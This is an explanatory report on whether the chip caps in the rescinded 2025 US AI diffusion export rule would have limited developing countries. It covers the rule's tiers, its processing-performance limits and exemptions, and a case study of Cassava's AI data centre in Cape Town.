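# Would the chip caps in the 2025 US AI diffusion rule have limited developing countries?

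## What the rule allowed and what became of it

The US Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. This export regulation capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could import up to the end of 2027. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration removed most of the rule's text from the regulations in November 2026.

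Whether the caps would have held back developing countries is therefore a hypothetical question. "Developing country" here means a country that the World Bank classes as low-income or middle-income. That excludes Singapore and the Gulf states, which faced the same caps but are rich. The cap most people quoted, about 50,000 chips per country, covered only one of the four routes by which a country could get chips.

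### AI chips and why the United States controls them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Training an AI model (fitting its internal numbers to data) and running it afterwards both consist mostly of this arithmetic. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first developed for video games. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, became the usual standard of comparison. Companies install AI chips by the thousand in data centres, and customers elsewhere rent their use over the internet.

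The same chips can be used by a hospital or an army. In its statement on the rule, the White House cited the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and mass surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began restricting the chips in October 2022, with China as the main target. It revised the controls several times over the next two years, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). But chips sold freely to a third country could still be smuggled onward. The diffusion rule was meant to close that gap, but the White House also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and frontier training to stay in the United States. The rule was therefore partly a restriction and partly a sales policy, which helps explain its generous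 exemptions.

Under a foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan falls under US jurisdiction if US technology or software was used to make it. The diffusion rule extended this jurisdiction over advanced chips to every destination in the world and required a licence to send them anywhere, subject to exemptions.

### Three tiers

Lawyers and analysts soon called the rule's three groups of countries Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve of the partners were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. After some paperwork, companies based in Tier 1 could buy unlimited chips for use there without a licence. All 18 partners are high-income economies, so Tier 1 included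 no developing countries.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which the export regulations list as Country Group D:5. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, were in Tier 2 and faced caps. This group was very mixed, and *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, remarked that it put Singapore, a trusted US partner, together with Yemen.

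Developing countries in Tier 3 had no allowance to use up, because officials were to review licence applications under a presumption of denial. Perkins Coie's list of these countries includes China, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Syria, Belarus, Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua, Afghanistan and Cambodia. The African members include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic, Eritrea, Somalia, Sudan, South Sudan and Zimbabwe. Some of these are among the poorest countries in the world. It is fair to say that US chip policy limited them, but it did so through arms-embargo restrictions that predated the diffusion rule and outlasted it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which the department confirmed that a licence requirement of November 2023 still covered companies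 from these countries wherever they operated.

Throughout the scheme, a buyer's tier depended on where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters as well as on where the chips would be located. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia counted as Chinese, and a Brazilian firm that wanted to build in Germany could not use the licence-free channel open to German firms.

### The unit of measurement

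The rule set its caps in total processing performance (TPP) rather than number of chips, because chips differ in speed. A chip's TPP is the highest number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number it works on. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, for example, has the same TPP either way.

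MP-IDSA calculates how many H100 chips the country cap allowed. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 990 × 16, or 15,840. Dividing the cap of 790 million TPP by that figure gives 49,874 chips, which is usually rounded to 50,000.

The think tank notes that Nvidia's specifications also give the H100 a rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which the chip reaches when it can skip unneeded entries in the data (known as sparsity). The export regulations use the highest rate theoretically possible. If that meant the rate with sparsity, each H100 would count as 31,664 TPP, and the cap would fall by half, to about 24,950 chips.

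Officials seem to have used the lower weight per chip, which counts H100s without sparsity. The White House translated three of the rule's limits into "advanced GPUs": 1,700 for the small-order exemption, 50,000 for the country cap and 320,000 for the largest company allowance. Dividing the legal limits by 15,840 TPP per chip gives 1,698, 49,874 and 319,697. Counting sparsity would halve those results, so it is hard to see how officials could have reached all three figures that way. An "H100-equivalent" is therefore about 15,800 TPP. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them fit under the same limit.

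### Small orders without a licence

The first of the four routes into a Tier 2 country was a licence exception for what the regulation calls low processing performance. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a licence, and the chips did not count toward the country cap. Anyone outside the embargoed tier could use the exception. The White House expected "the overwhelming majority of chip orders" to fall under it, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

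The limit came mostly from how the rule defined a buyer. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) defines the "ultimate consignee" as the ultimate parent entity that owns the chips, so a company could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. Splitting orders among exporters would not have helped either, because shipments from all exporters counted toward one annual total. However, any number of separate buyers in a country could use the exception, and the allowance renewed every January.

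A less noticed clause loosened the limits further by letting a buyer based in a Tier 1 country count its chips against the allowance of whichever company would operate them. An American leasing firm, for instance, could apparently own chips in the server rooms of several African customers and count each batch against that customer's allowance of 1,700.

The paperwork was light for an export control. The buyer signed a statement that it was within its limit, and the exporter sent a copy to BIS within 30 days of shipment. BIS required advance notice of a shipment totalling 3.2 million TPP, roughly 200 H100s. Chips that manufacturers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, had a separate exception.

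### Licences under the country cap

A buyer who wanted more than that and had no special status needed a licence, and only these licences counted towards the country cap. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gave applications "a presumption of approval" until the licences for a country totalled 790 million TPP over 2025 to 2027. After that, applications came under "a policy of denial", which Perkins Coie takes to mean that BIS would refuse them.

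The cap of 790 million TPP was a single total for the three years, with no new allowance each January. BIS would add up the TPP it had licensed to each destination since the start of 2025, and anything imported earlier "will not count toward country allocations". Chips that a country had stocked up on in 2024 would therefore not have used any of its cap, even though the paragraph that excludes them also describes the cap as a limit on "cumulative installed base". But BIS would count chips when it licensed them, so a chip could use up part of the cap before it was delivered.

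Applicants had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity in it. Licences would generally last one year. These conditions made it hard for a ministry or a developer to reserve a share of the national allowance for a project it had not yet financed. They also let an early, well-funded buyer take most of the allowance before slower ones applied. The text contains no rule for dividing the allowance among buyers within a country.

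A government could as much as double its country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100-equivalents), by giving the United States assurances. The White House described these as arrangements that would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with American ones. The rule included a list for governments that had given assurances, but the list was empty at publication. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave no allocations for the years after 2027, citing changes in security needs, world politics and the AI industry.

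### Trusted companies from Tier 1 countries

Under the third route, companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners could apply to become universal validated end users (UVEUs). Once approved, a company could install chips in its own data centres in any Tier 2 country without a licence for each shipment. BIS stated that these chips would not count against country allocations.

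A UVEU could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the Tier 1 countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power there. The total included all the computing power that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so the allowance grew with the company. A UVEU with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put 70,000 of them in Kenya, which is more than Kenya's whole country cap, and none of them would have counted toward that cap. It could have placed the full 7% in each of three countries and the remaining 4% in a fourth.

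In practice this was a route for the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They had so many chips that 7% of the total was a large number. They were also better placed than most to meet the security conditions, which included FedRAMP High (the strictest US government security standard for commercial cloud services), staff vetting, twice-yearly chip accounts and a supply chain free of advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. A UVEU had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data centre location. A large part of a developing country's possible supply therefore depended on whether an American cloud company wanted to build there, and the country's government had limited influence over that decision.

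### Trusted companies in a single country

Companies from Tier 2 countries could not become UVEUs, but they could apply to become national validated end users (NVEUs), as could companies from Tier 1. An NVEU had to meet the same basic security standards, possibly with further requirements depending on the country. It received its own chip allowance for one named country and needed a second authorisation to build in another. Like a UVEU's chips, an NVEU's chips did not count towards the country cap.

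The allowance rose by quarter. The figures are cumulative, so each row includes the ones above it.

| Period | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | About this many H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
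| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064 | 320,000 |

From the second quarter of 2025, a single national validated end user (NVEU) could have held more computing power than the country cap allowed for all ordinary licence holders combined. By 2027, its allowance would have been more than six times the cap. The rule did not limit the number of NVEUs per country.

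The caps could still have limited some companies, because BIS had discretion over each application for the status. The rule was also unclear on one important condition. Its section on applications says that assurances from the host government "may be sought" before BIS grants the status, while the guidelines at the end say that a company from a Tier 2 country is eligible if its government has an arrangement with the United States. It never became clear whether BIS would have treated such an arrangement as a requirement. If it had, even a well-run data centre company in a country without one would have been limited to the small-order exemption and its share of the cap.

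Both kinds of validated company also needed special permission to train a closed model (one whose developer does not publish its internal numbers) in a Tier 2 country if the training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Perkins Coie put that threshold at roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had needed. The companies could still run finished models and adapt them in most ways.

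None of the four routes restricted Tier 2 users' ordinary renting of computing power from data centres abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The diffusion rule did put conditions on renting out chips to train the most advanced closed models. Below that level, a company in Nairobi could use chips in Frankfurt without drawing on Kenya's cap. The caps applied to where chips were located, which matters more to a government that wants the industry on its own soil than to a start-up that wants computing time.

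### From publication to removal

The Biden administration announced the rule on 13 January 2025, and it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, two days later. It was an "interim final rule", which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Exporters had 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025, and until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements for data centres. They could use the licence exceptions, including the one for small orders, from the start.

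On 13 May 2025 the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The department told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

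Replacing the diffusion rule took eighteen months. The Commerce Department sent a follow-up rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, about the status of the May 2025 announcement. The GAO replied on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

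BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule, which it said "has never been enforced", in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and introduced new licence requirements, including for five named countries. The tiers, the country caps, the small-order exemption and the two company allowances are gone. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the department kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing.

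### Why the question is counterfactual

Since the compliance date passed without enforcement, there is no record of countries reaching their caps or of BIS turning buyers away because of them. But countries' purchases and plans from 2025 and 2026, when no cap was in force, can be compared with the limits to judge which of them the limits would have stopped. A limit is binding if it would have stopped a purchase that was otherwise going ahead.

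The comparison is informative but imperfect. The caps ran to the end of 2027, so some of the evidence has to come from announced plans, and developers announce more than they build. Some buyers may have rushed orders through before May 2025, or delayed them afterwards because of legal uncertainty. Companies would also have adapted if the rule had been enforced. A developer facing a full country cap would have had good reason to apply for NVEU status or look for an American partner that qualified as a UVEU.

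Whether a country exceeded its cap would have depended as much on who owned the chips as on how many it imported. A Tier 2 country could have imported 200,000 H100-equivalents and stayed within its cap if approved hyperscalers owned 160,000 of them and the other 40,000 came in under licence. But if one local company without NVEU status had wanted 60,000, the cap would have blocked the purchase unless the country's government had first given assurances.

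## Converting the limits into chips, megawatts and money

Governments and companies announce AI projects in chips, megawatts or dollars, and rarely in total processing performance (TPP). Comparing those plans with the diffusion rule's limits means converting them to TPP, and the result depends heavily on the chip model. A country could have fitted about 49,900 H100s under its cap, but only about 13,200 of the fastest chips Nvidia had released by the end of 2025.

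### How many chips fitted under each limit

Most estimates start from the H100. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) multiply the chip's peak rate of 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second by eight to get 15,831 TPP. The cap of 790 million TPP therefore allows 49,901 chips. Starting from the 16-bit rate gives almost the same number.

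*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses SemiAnalysis's numbers to convert the cap into newer chips. The cap equals 21,987 B200s, which Nvidia introduced in 2024, or 13,192 GB300s. The GB300 combines Nvidia's 2025 chip, the B300, with an Nvidia central processor. Dividing the cap by those counts gives about 36,000 TPP for a B200 and 60,000 for a GB300.

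Nvidia announced its next chip, Rubin, in January 2026 with two peak rates for 4-bit arithmetic: 50,000 trillion operations per second for running models and 35,000 trillion for training them. Multiplying these by four gives 200,000 and 140,000 TPP. BIS never had to decide which figure would count, so the last row gives a range.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips under the country cap | Chips per buyer per year under the low-volume exemption |
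|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,831 | 49,900 | 1,700 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 22,000 | 750 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | 13,200 | 450 |
| Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000 | 4,000 to 5,600 | 130 to 190 |

The GB300's score is a little misleading. A chip can have a different TPP at each bit length, and the export regulations use the highest one. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the B300's peak as 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 for 8-bit work and 56,000 for 4-bit work, and the higher figure is its official score. (The GB300 version is slightly faster, which explains its 60,000.) The older B200 scores 36,000 and is about as fast as the B300 at 8-bit and 16-bit work, yet each B300 would have used up over 50% more of a country's allowance.

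A country that filled its cap with B300s and used them for 16-bit training would have had the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s. Companies use 4-bit arithmetic to run finished models, so the B300's extra speed at that precision would have helped a buyer who wanted to offer a public chatbot. A university that wanted to train its own models would have done better to order B200s.

### Whether better chips shrank the cap

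Harithas argues that the caps looked generous but would have become more restrictive as chips improved. If performance doubles every 1.9 years, a rate taken from the research institute Epoch AI, the cap would allow only about 6,400 chips of the 2027 generation. At Rubin's announced speeds, it would allow fewer than that a year earlier. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found faster progress in their data on 102 Nvidia data-centre chips, with 16-bit performance doubling every 1.43 years.

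The cap would have allowed fewer GB300s than H100s, but 13,200 GB300s and 49,900 H100s provide the same computing power measured in TPP. Leaving aside the oddity about 4-bit arithmetic, a project that needed 20,000 H100s' worth of computing in 2025 would have needed the same share of the cap in 2027, with fewer machines and less electricity.

A country under a fixed cap loses ground relative to others, and the schedule set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives an idea of how fast. The allowance for one national validated end user (NVEU) rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country cap began at 1.25 times one NVEU's allowance and did not rise. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says in its preamble that BIS set the NVEU allowances about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced training to need.

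The erosion would have quickly hurt a country that wanted to train its own competitive models. It would have mattered much less to a country that mainly wanted to run existing models for its hospitals or tax office, unless local demand grew about as fast as the frontier.

The cap was also looser than a simple import quota. BIS wrote that chips lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale would "no longer count toward the allocation". A country at its limit could therefore have retired old chips and imported new ones with the same total TPP. BIS planned to track the allocation through the purchase orders in licence applications, so it is less clear how it would have learned that a chip had failed. It promised to publish running totals, so buyers could have checked how much of the cap remained.

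### The dispute over sparse figures

The Indian think tank MP-IDSA uses an alternative count that includes sparsity, which would have halved every limit in the rule. The H100's specifications list the same peak, about 1,979 trillion operations per second, for 8-bit work on ordinary, or "dense", data and for 16-bit work on sparse data. Patel and colleagues multiply the 8-bit rate by 8, and the think tank multiplies the 16-bit rate by 16.

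MP-IDSA used the sparse rate because it took that to be the highest possible rate, which the US regulations call for. The US control list, which *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) quotes in a footnote, defines TPP as twice the chip's "MacTOPS" multiplied by the bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each of those consists of one multiplication and one addition, so doubling the MacTOPS gives the ordinary count of operations per second, and TPP is that count multiplied by the bit length.

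Del Sozzo and colleagues read the regulations differently, stating that TPP values are for dense data and leaving sparsity out even for chips that support it.

The White House's round figures already suggested that TPP was counted on dense data, and a later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) all but confirms it. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January 2026, relaxed the policy on selling certain chips to China. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, as defined in the control list's technical note, and officials named Nvidia's H200 as an example. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. Its TPP is about 15,800 on dense data and about 31,700 on sparse data. Only the dense figure is below 21,000, so BIS must have been using dense figures.

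MP-IDSA pointed out a larger error in an article in *The Diplomat*, which had equated the cap with about 50,000 A100s. The A100 is the H100's much slower predecessor, so anyone who relied on the article would have thought the cap was far tighter than it was.

Dense figures are still theoretical peaks. Patel and colleagues report that an H100 falls more than 25% short of its advertised rate even on repeated matrix multiplication, the task it does best. Buyers would therefore have used part of their allowance on speed they never got. The same analysts thought that Nvidia and AMD might respond by advertising lower, more realistic numbers, which would have allowed more chips under the same cap.

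### Megawatts

Developers usually describe a data centre by its power supply. BIS published no conversion from TPP to megawatts, so the figures here are rough estimates. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, and Del Sozzo and colleagues give 1,100 watts for the B300. The rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling also use power. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, about 1,275 watts per chip, before the building's cooling. Doubling the chip's rating to cover all of this seems reasonable, and gives 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2.2 kilowatts per B300 or GB300.

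At those rates, a country that filled its cap with H100s would have needed about 70 megawatts (49,900 × 1.4 kilowatts), or about 29 megawatts with GB300s (13,200 × 2.2 kilowatts). B300s without Nvidia's central processor score slightly lower, so the cap would have allowed about 14,100 of them, drawing 31 megawatts.

This conversion makes it easier to compare announced projects with the limits. One megawatt supports about 455 GB300s, or 27 million TPP, which is almost exactly one buyer's yearly allowance under the low-volume exemption. A 100-megawatt campus would hold nearly three and a half times a country's cap if filled with GB300s, and about 1.4 times the cap if filled with H100s.

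Announced megawatts are only a rough guide to how many AI chips a site will hold. Developers tend to quote the full planned supply of a site that they will build in phases, and ordinary servers may use much of that power. Some developers quote only the power for the computers, without cooling, so their sites would hold more chips than calculated here.

### Dollars

Harithas puts the price of 50,000 H100s in early 2025 at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 13,000 GB300s, which would have used up nearly all of a country's cap, cost "on the order of" $1 billion. The first figure is for chips and the second is for a cluster, but they are close enough for this purpose.

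Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, among the fastest Nvidia chips of each year, 16-bit speed rose by 68.7% a year and launch price by 22.7%, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 27% a year. On that trend, the chips to fill a country's cap would have cost about $0.9 billion in 2026 and less than $0.7 billion in 2027. Actual prices can stay above this trend for a long time when chips are scarce, so these rough estimates are a better guide to the direction of prices than to what any buyer would pay.

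| Limit | H100-equivalents | Megawatts, as H100s | Megawatts, as GB300s | Cost of H100s at the early 2025 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exemption, one buyer, one year | 1,700 | 2.4 | 1 | $42 million |
| Low-volume exemption, one buyer, three years | 5,100 | 7 | 3 | $127 million |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 | 70 | 29 | $1.25 billion |
| Country cap doubled by government assurances | 99,800 | 140 | 58 | $2.5 billion |
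| One NVEU in one country, 2027 | 319,900 | 450 | 186 | $8 billion |

Filling the cap took less money and less electricity each year. A country that could not have afforded 790 million TPP in 2025 might have been able to in 2027, so the cap could have begun to limit some countries late in the period even if it did not at first.

### How far the exemption stretched

A buyer that used the full low-volume exemption in each of the three years could have imported 80.7 million TPP, or about 5,100 H100-equivalents. Ten such buyers could have imported slightly more than the country cap. A country with a few telephone companies, a large bank and several private universities had that many potential buyers, though each would have had to spend well over $100 million at 2025 prices.

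Buyers could apparently also have combined the exemption with a licence. In the statement BIS required, a buyer certified only how much it had received under the exemption, not under licences. A company that wanted 10,000 H100-equivalents over three years could then have imported 5,100 without a licence and drawn only 4,900 from the country's cap.

BIS closed off the obvious ways of stretching the exemption further. Its rule that subsidiaries shared their ultimate parent's allowance could have been a problem for the public sector, which is an important buyer in many poorer countries. BIS's text has no separate provision for governments, so where the state owns the universities, the research council and the telephone company, an official could have read the rule as giving all of them a single allowance.

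The exemption did not cover transfers within a country either. A firm could not have imported 1,700 chips and resold them to local start-ups in batches of fifty, but it could have kept them and rented out time on them.

Buyers also could not use the exemption for purchases through distributors. BIS stated this in the rule's preamble, and the US Census Bureau repeated it in a notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025). The regulation required exporters to ship "directly to a single ultimate consignee", but allowed goods to pass through intermediaries on the way. A freight company could presumably have handled the shipment, but a reseller that bought the chips and sold them on could not have used the exemption.

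This restriction might have mattered more to a university in a small market than the limit of 1,700. Makers of specialised computers often sell in such markets only through local resellers. The university would have had to buy directly from a manufacturer abroad or apply for a licence. BIS would probably have granted the licence, but the chips would then have counted towards the country's cap.

### The claim about most orders

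The White House's assurance that "the overwhelming majority of chip orders" would fall under the exemption is plausible. BIS expected the whole rule to add only about 800 paperwork submissions, which suggests that officials did not expect many large orders. But the assurance concerns the number of orders, and orders differ enormously in size. If buyers placed 99 orders for 100 chips each and one order for 20,000, the exemption would cover 99% of the orders but only about a third of the chips.

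Patel and colleagues responded to the White House's argument by pointing to large orders. They noted that a single cloud company could use up a country's entire cap by building one cluster of 20,000 GB200s (the B200 with Nvidia's central processor) or 13,000 GB300s, which was not very big by industry standards. They added that small orders were a convenient way to smuggle chips, so a high share of exempt orders did not show that the controls worked well.

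Both sides have a point, but about different buyers. A hospital or university department would probably never have noticed the cap. But a country's total supply depends mostly on a few very large projects, and the cap's effect on those depends on who owns the cluster, and hardly at all on what share of orders fell under the exemption. The SemiAnalysis example works only if the cloud company has no special status, because an approved hyperscaler's chips did not count towards the cap. Patel and colleagues themselves thought the rule might not reduce total chip shipments by much, partly because American hyperscalers would take over some of the building abroad.

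### A test for each country

Three questions, taken in order, decide whether the caps would have limited a particular country's purchases or plans.

1. Would any buyer have wanted more than about 1,700 H100-equivalents in one year? If none did, and they could buy directly, nobody needed a licence and the cap was irrelevant.
2. Would the chips that did need a licence have come to more than 49,900 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027? Below that total, BIS would have presumed approval.
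3. Could the companies behind the largest purchases have become universal validated end users (UVEUs) or NVEUs? If so, their chips drop out of the total.

The cap was binding only if the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no. The third requires the most judgement, because much would have depended on BIS's discretion. If different companies owned and operated the chips, BIS also required both to be approved, so an approved American owner could not have hired an unapproved local firm to run them.

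A planned 50-megawatt campus full of GB300s would hold about 22,700 chips, or 86,000 H100-equivalents, far above the exemption and well above the cap. A hyperscaler with UVEU status could have owned and run it if the company had at least 1.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so that the campus stayed within 7% of its total. A local developer without NVEU status would have reached the cap a little over halfway through. The developer could have finished the campus only if its government had given the United States the assurances that doubled the cap, and if other buyers had left enough of the cap unused.

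## South Africa and Kenya: plans far below the cap

South Africa's best-known order of AI chips exceeded the low-volume exemption by about 285 chips. Kenya's best-known AI project had no data centre more than two years after it was announced. The cap would not have stopped either one, although both countries have larger plans that could have reached it.

### Cassava's chips in Cape Town

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean telecoms billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is a pan-African group with fibre networks and data centres. In March 2025, when the diffusion rule had been issued but exporters did not yet have to comply, Cassava announced a deal with Nvidia to build "AI factories", Nvidia's name for data centres full of AI chips. The first was due to open in South Africa by June 2025, according to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025), with others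 to follow in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

TechCentral, a South African news site, reported that the first site would have 3,000 GPUs and that the whole programme might cost up to $720 million. Techpoint Africa put the total at 12,000 GPUs in the five countries over three to four years. At $720 million, that comes to $60,000 per GPU, more than twice the price of an H100 at the time, so the budget presumably included servers, networking and buildings.

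The site opened late and with fewer chips. In November 2025 Masiyiwa told a Cape Town conference that Nvidia had counted only 80 of its GPUs in all of Africa (he must have meant data-centre chips) and that he had asked for 12,000. He said they were "already here" and that about 28 containerised shipments had come by air, ITWeb (2025) reported. Probably not all 12,000 had arrived, since Brainstorm, ITWeb's magazine, put Cape Town's share at 3,000 and said that work in Egypt had yet to begin. In March 2026 Cassava Technologies was still installing the South African site, according to its *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*.

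The best evidence of what Cassava installed comes from TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its June 2026 list ranks the Cape Town machine 36th, with Nvidia H200s and 285,696 "cores", a count that includes both the cores of the ordinary processors and the 132 processing units on each H200. A server of this model has two 48-core processors and eight H200s, or 1,152 cores, so the total works out to exactly 248 servers and 1,984 H200s. *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026) reports that a Cassava executive, Boyd Chislett, put the number at more than 2,000 in November 2026. Cape Town therefore has about two-thirds of the 3,000 chips in the early reports.

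Cassava planned to pay for the first stage itself. Its chief executive, Hardy Pemhiwa, said in an interview that the company had to put in its own capital, "however limited", rather than expect others to go first. In an announcement with the Rockefeller Foundation, he said the intended users were start-ups, larger companies, the public sector and educational institutions. Cassava also sells access to AI models on its own hardware, including Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*.

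### An order just above the exemption

The 1,984 H200s in Cape Town total 31.4 million TPP, at about 15,800 TPP each. One buyer's yearly exemption of 26.9 million TPP would have covered 1,699 of them, so Cassava would have needed a licence to import them all in one calendar year.

Cassava's order narrowly meets the first part of the three-part test but fails the second. It would have used 4% of South Africa's cap, or 6% if Cassava had installed the 3,000 chips it first planned. The cap would have affected Cassava only if other buyers had used almost all of it.

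Cassava might not have needed a licence, because it could have imported 1,699 chips late in 2025 and the other 285 in January, under the next year's allowance. Even 3,000 chips would have fitted into two years' allowances. The buyer had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when it reached the annual maximum, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, but the rule did not stop it from buying more in January.

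Cassava's plans for five countries would have been harder to fit under the exemption. The allowance applied to the ultimate parent company, so chips for Egypt and South Africa would have counted against the same 26.9 million TPP. Importing 12,000 H200s over four years would have meant 3,000 a year, well above the limit. Five unconnected national companies could have imported the same number without a licence. Still, all 12,000 chips equal only 24% of one country's cap, and Cassava's imports would have been spread across five countries' caps.

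A smaller South African order shows how newer chips would have used up the exemption faster. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) describes a project by the cloud provider Stratos Lab and two partners, with more than 50 servers of eight B300s each. At 56,000 TPP per chip, 400 B300s come to 22.4 million TPP. That would have been most of a year's allowance, which covered up to 480 B300s. Stratos Lab could have used the exemption if it had bought directly from the Taiwanese manufacturer. If the partner that assembled the system had bought the servers and resold them, the sale would have needed a licence, because the exemption excluded purchases through distributors.

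### What a licence would have cost in time

A presumption of approval meant that BIS was likely to grant a licence, but not that it would do so quickly. US export regulations generally give agencies 90 days to resolve a licence application or refer it to the President, not counting time spent on some steps, such as checks on the buyer. Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay for Cassava, though it could have been longer.

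The company might have avoided even that on its original schedule. The Bureau of Industry and Security let chips already in transit on the compliance date, 15 May 2025, arrive under the old rules until 16 June, and the planned June opening implied deliveries at about that time.

The opening was planned for June 2025, but the builders were still at work that November, and the machine first appeared in the TOP500 list in June 2026. An application needed only a purchase order or similar contract, so BIS could have reviewed it during construction. A 90-day wait would probably not have been the longest delay. It would have mattered more to a company with a finished building and waiting customers, which is closer to Cassava's position now.

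### Where Cassava's parent company was based

This assumes that BIS would have treated Cassava as a company from a Tier 2 country. Its founder, Masiyiwa, comes from Zimbabwe, which was in the embargoed Tier 3. His nationality did not matter under the rule, but if Cassava's ultimate parent had been based in Zimbabwe, the company could not have used the exemption, and BIS would have reviewed any licence application with a presumption of denial.

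That seems unlikely. The older licence requirement for companies from embargoed countries was still in force when Cassava received its H200s, so either BIS gave Cassava a licence or the company did not count as Zimbabwean.

A parent company in a Tier 1 country such as the United Kingdom would have helped Cassava. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a presumption of approval for any recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a favoured country, apparently with no limit on quantity. Even with such a parent, Cassava would have had no use for universal validated end user (UVEU) status, because it was building in Africa and a UVEU had to keep most of its chips in Tier 1 countries.

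### Cassava's larger plans

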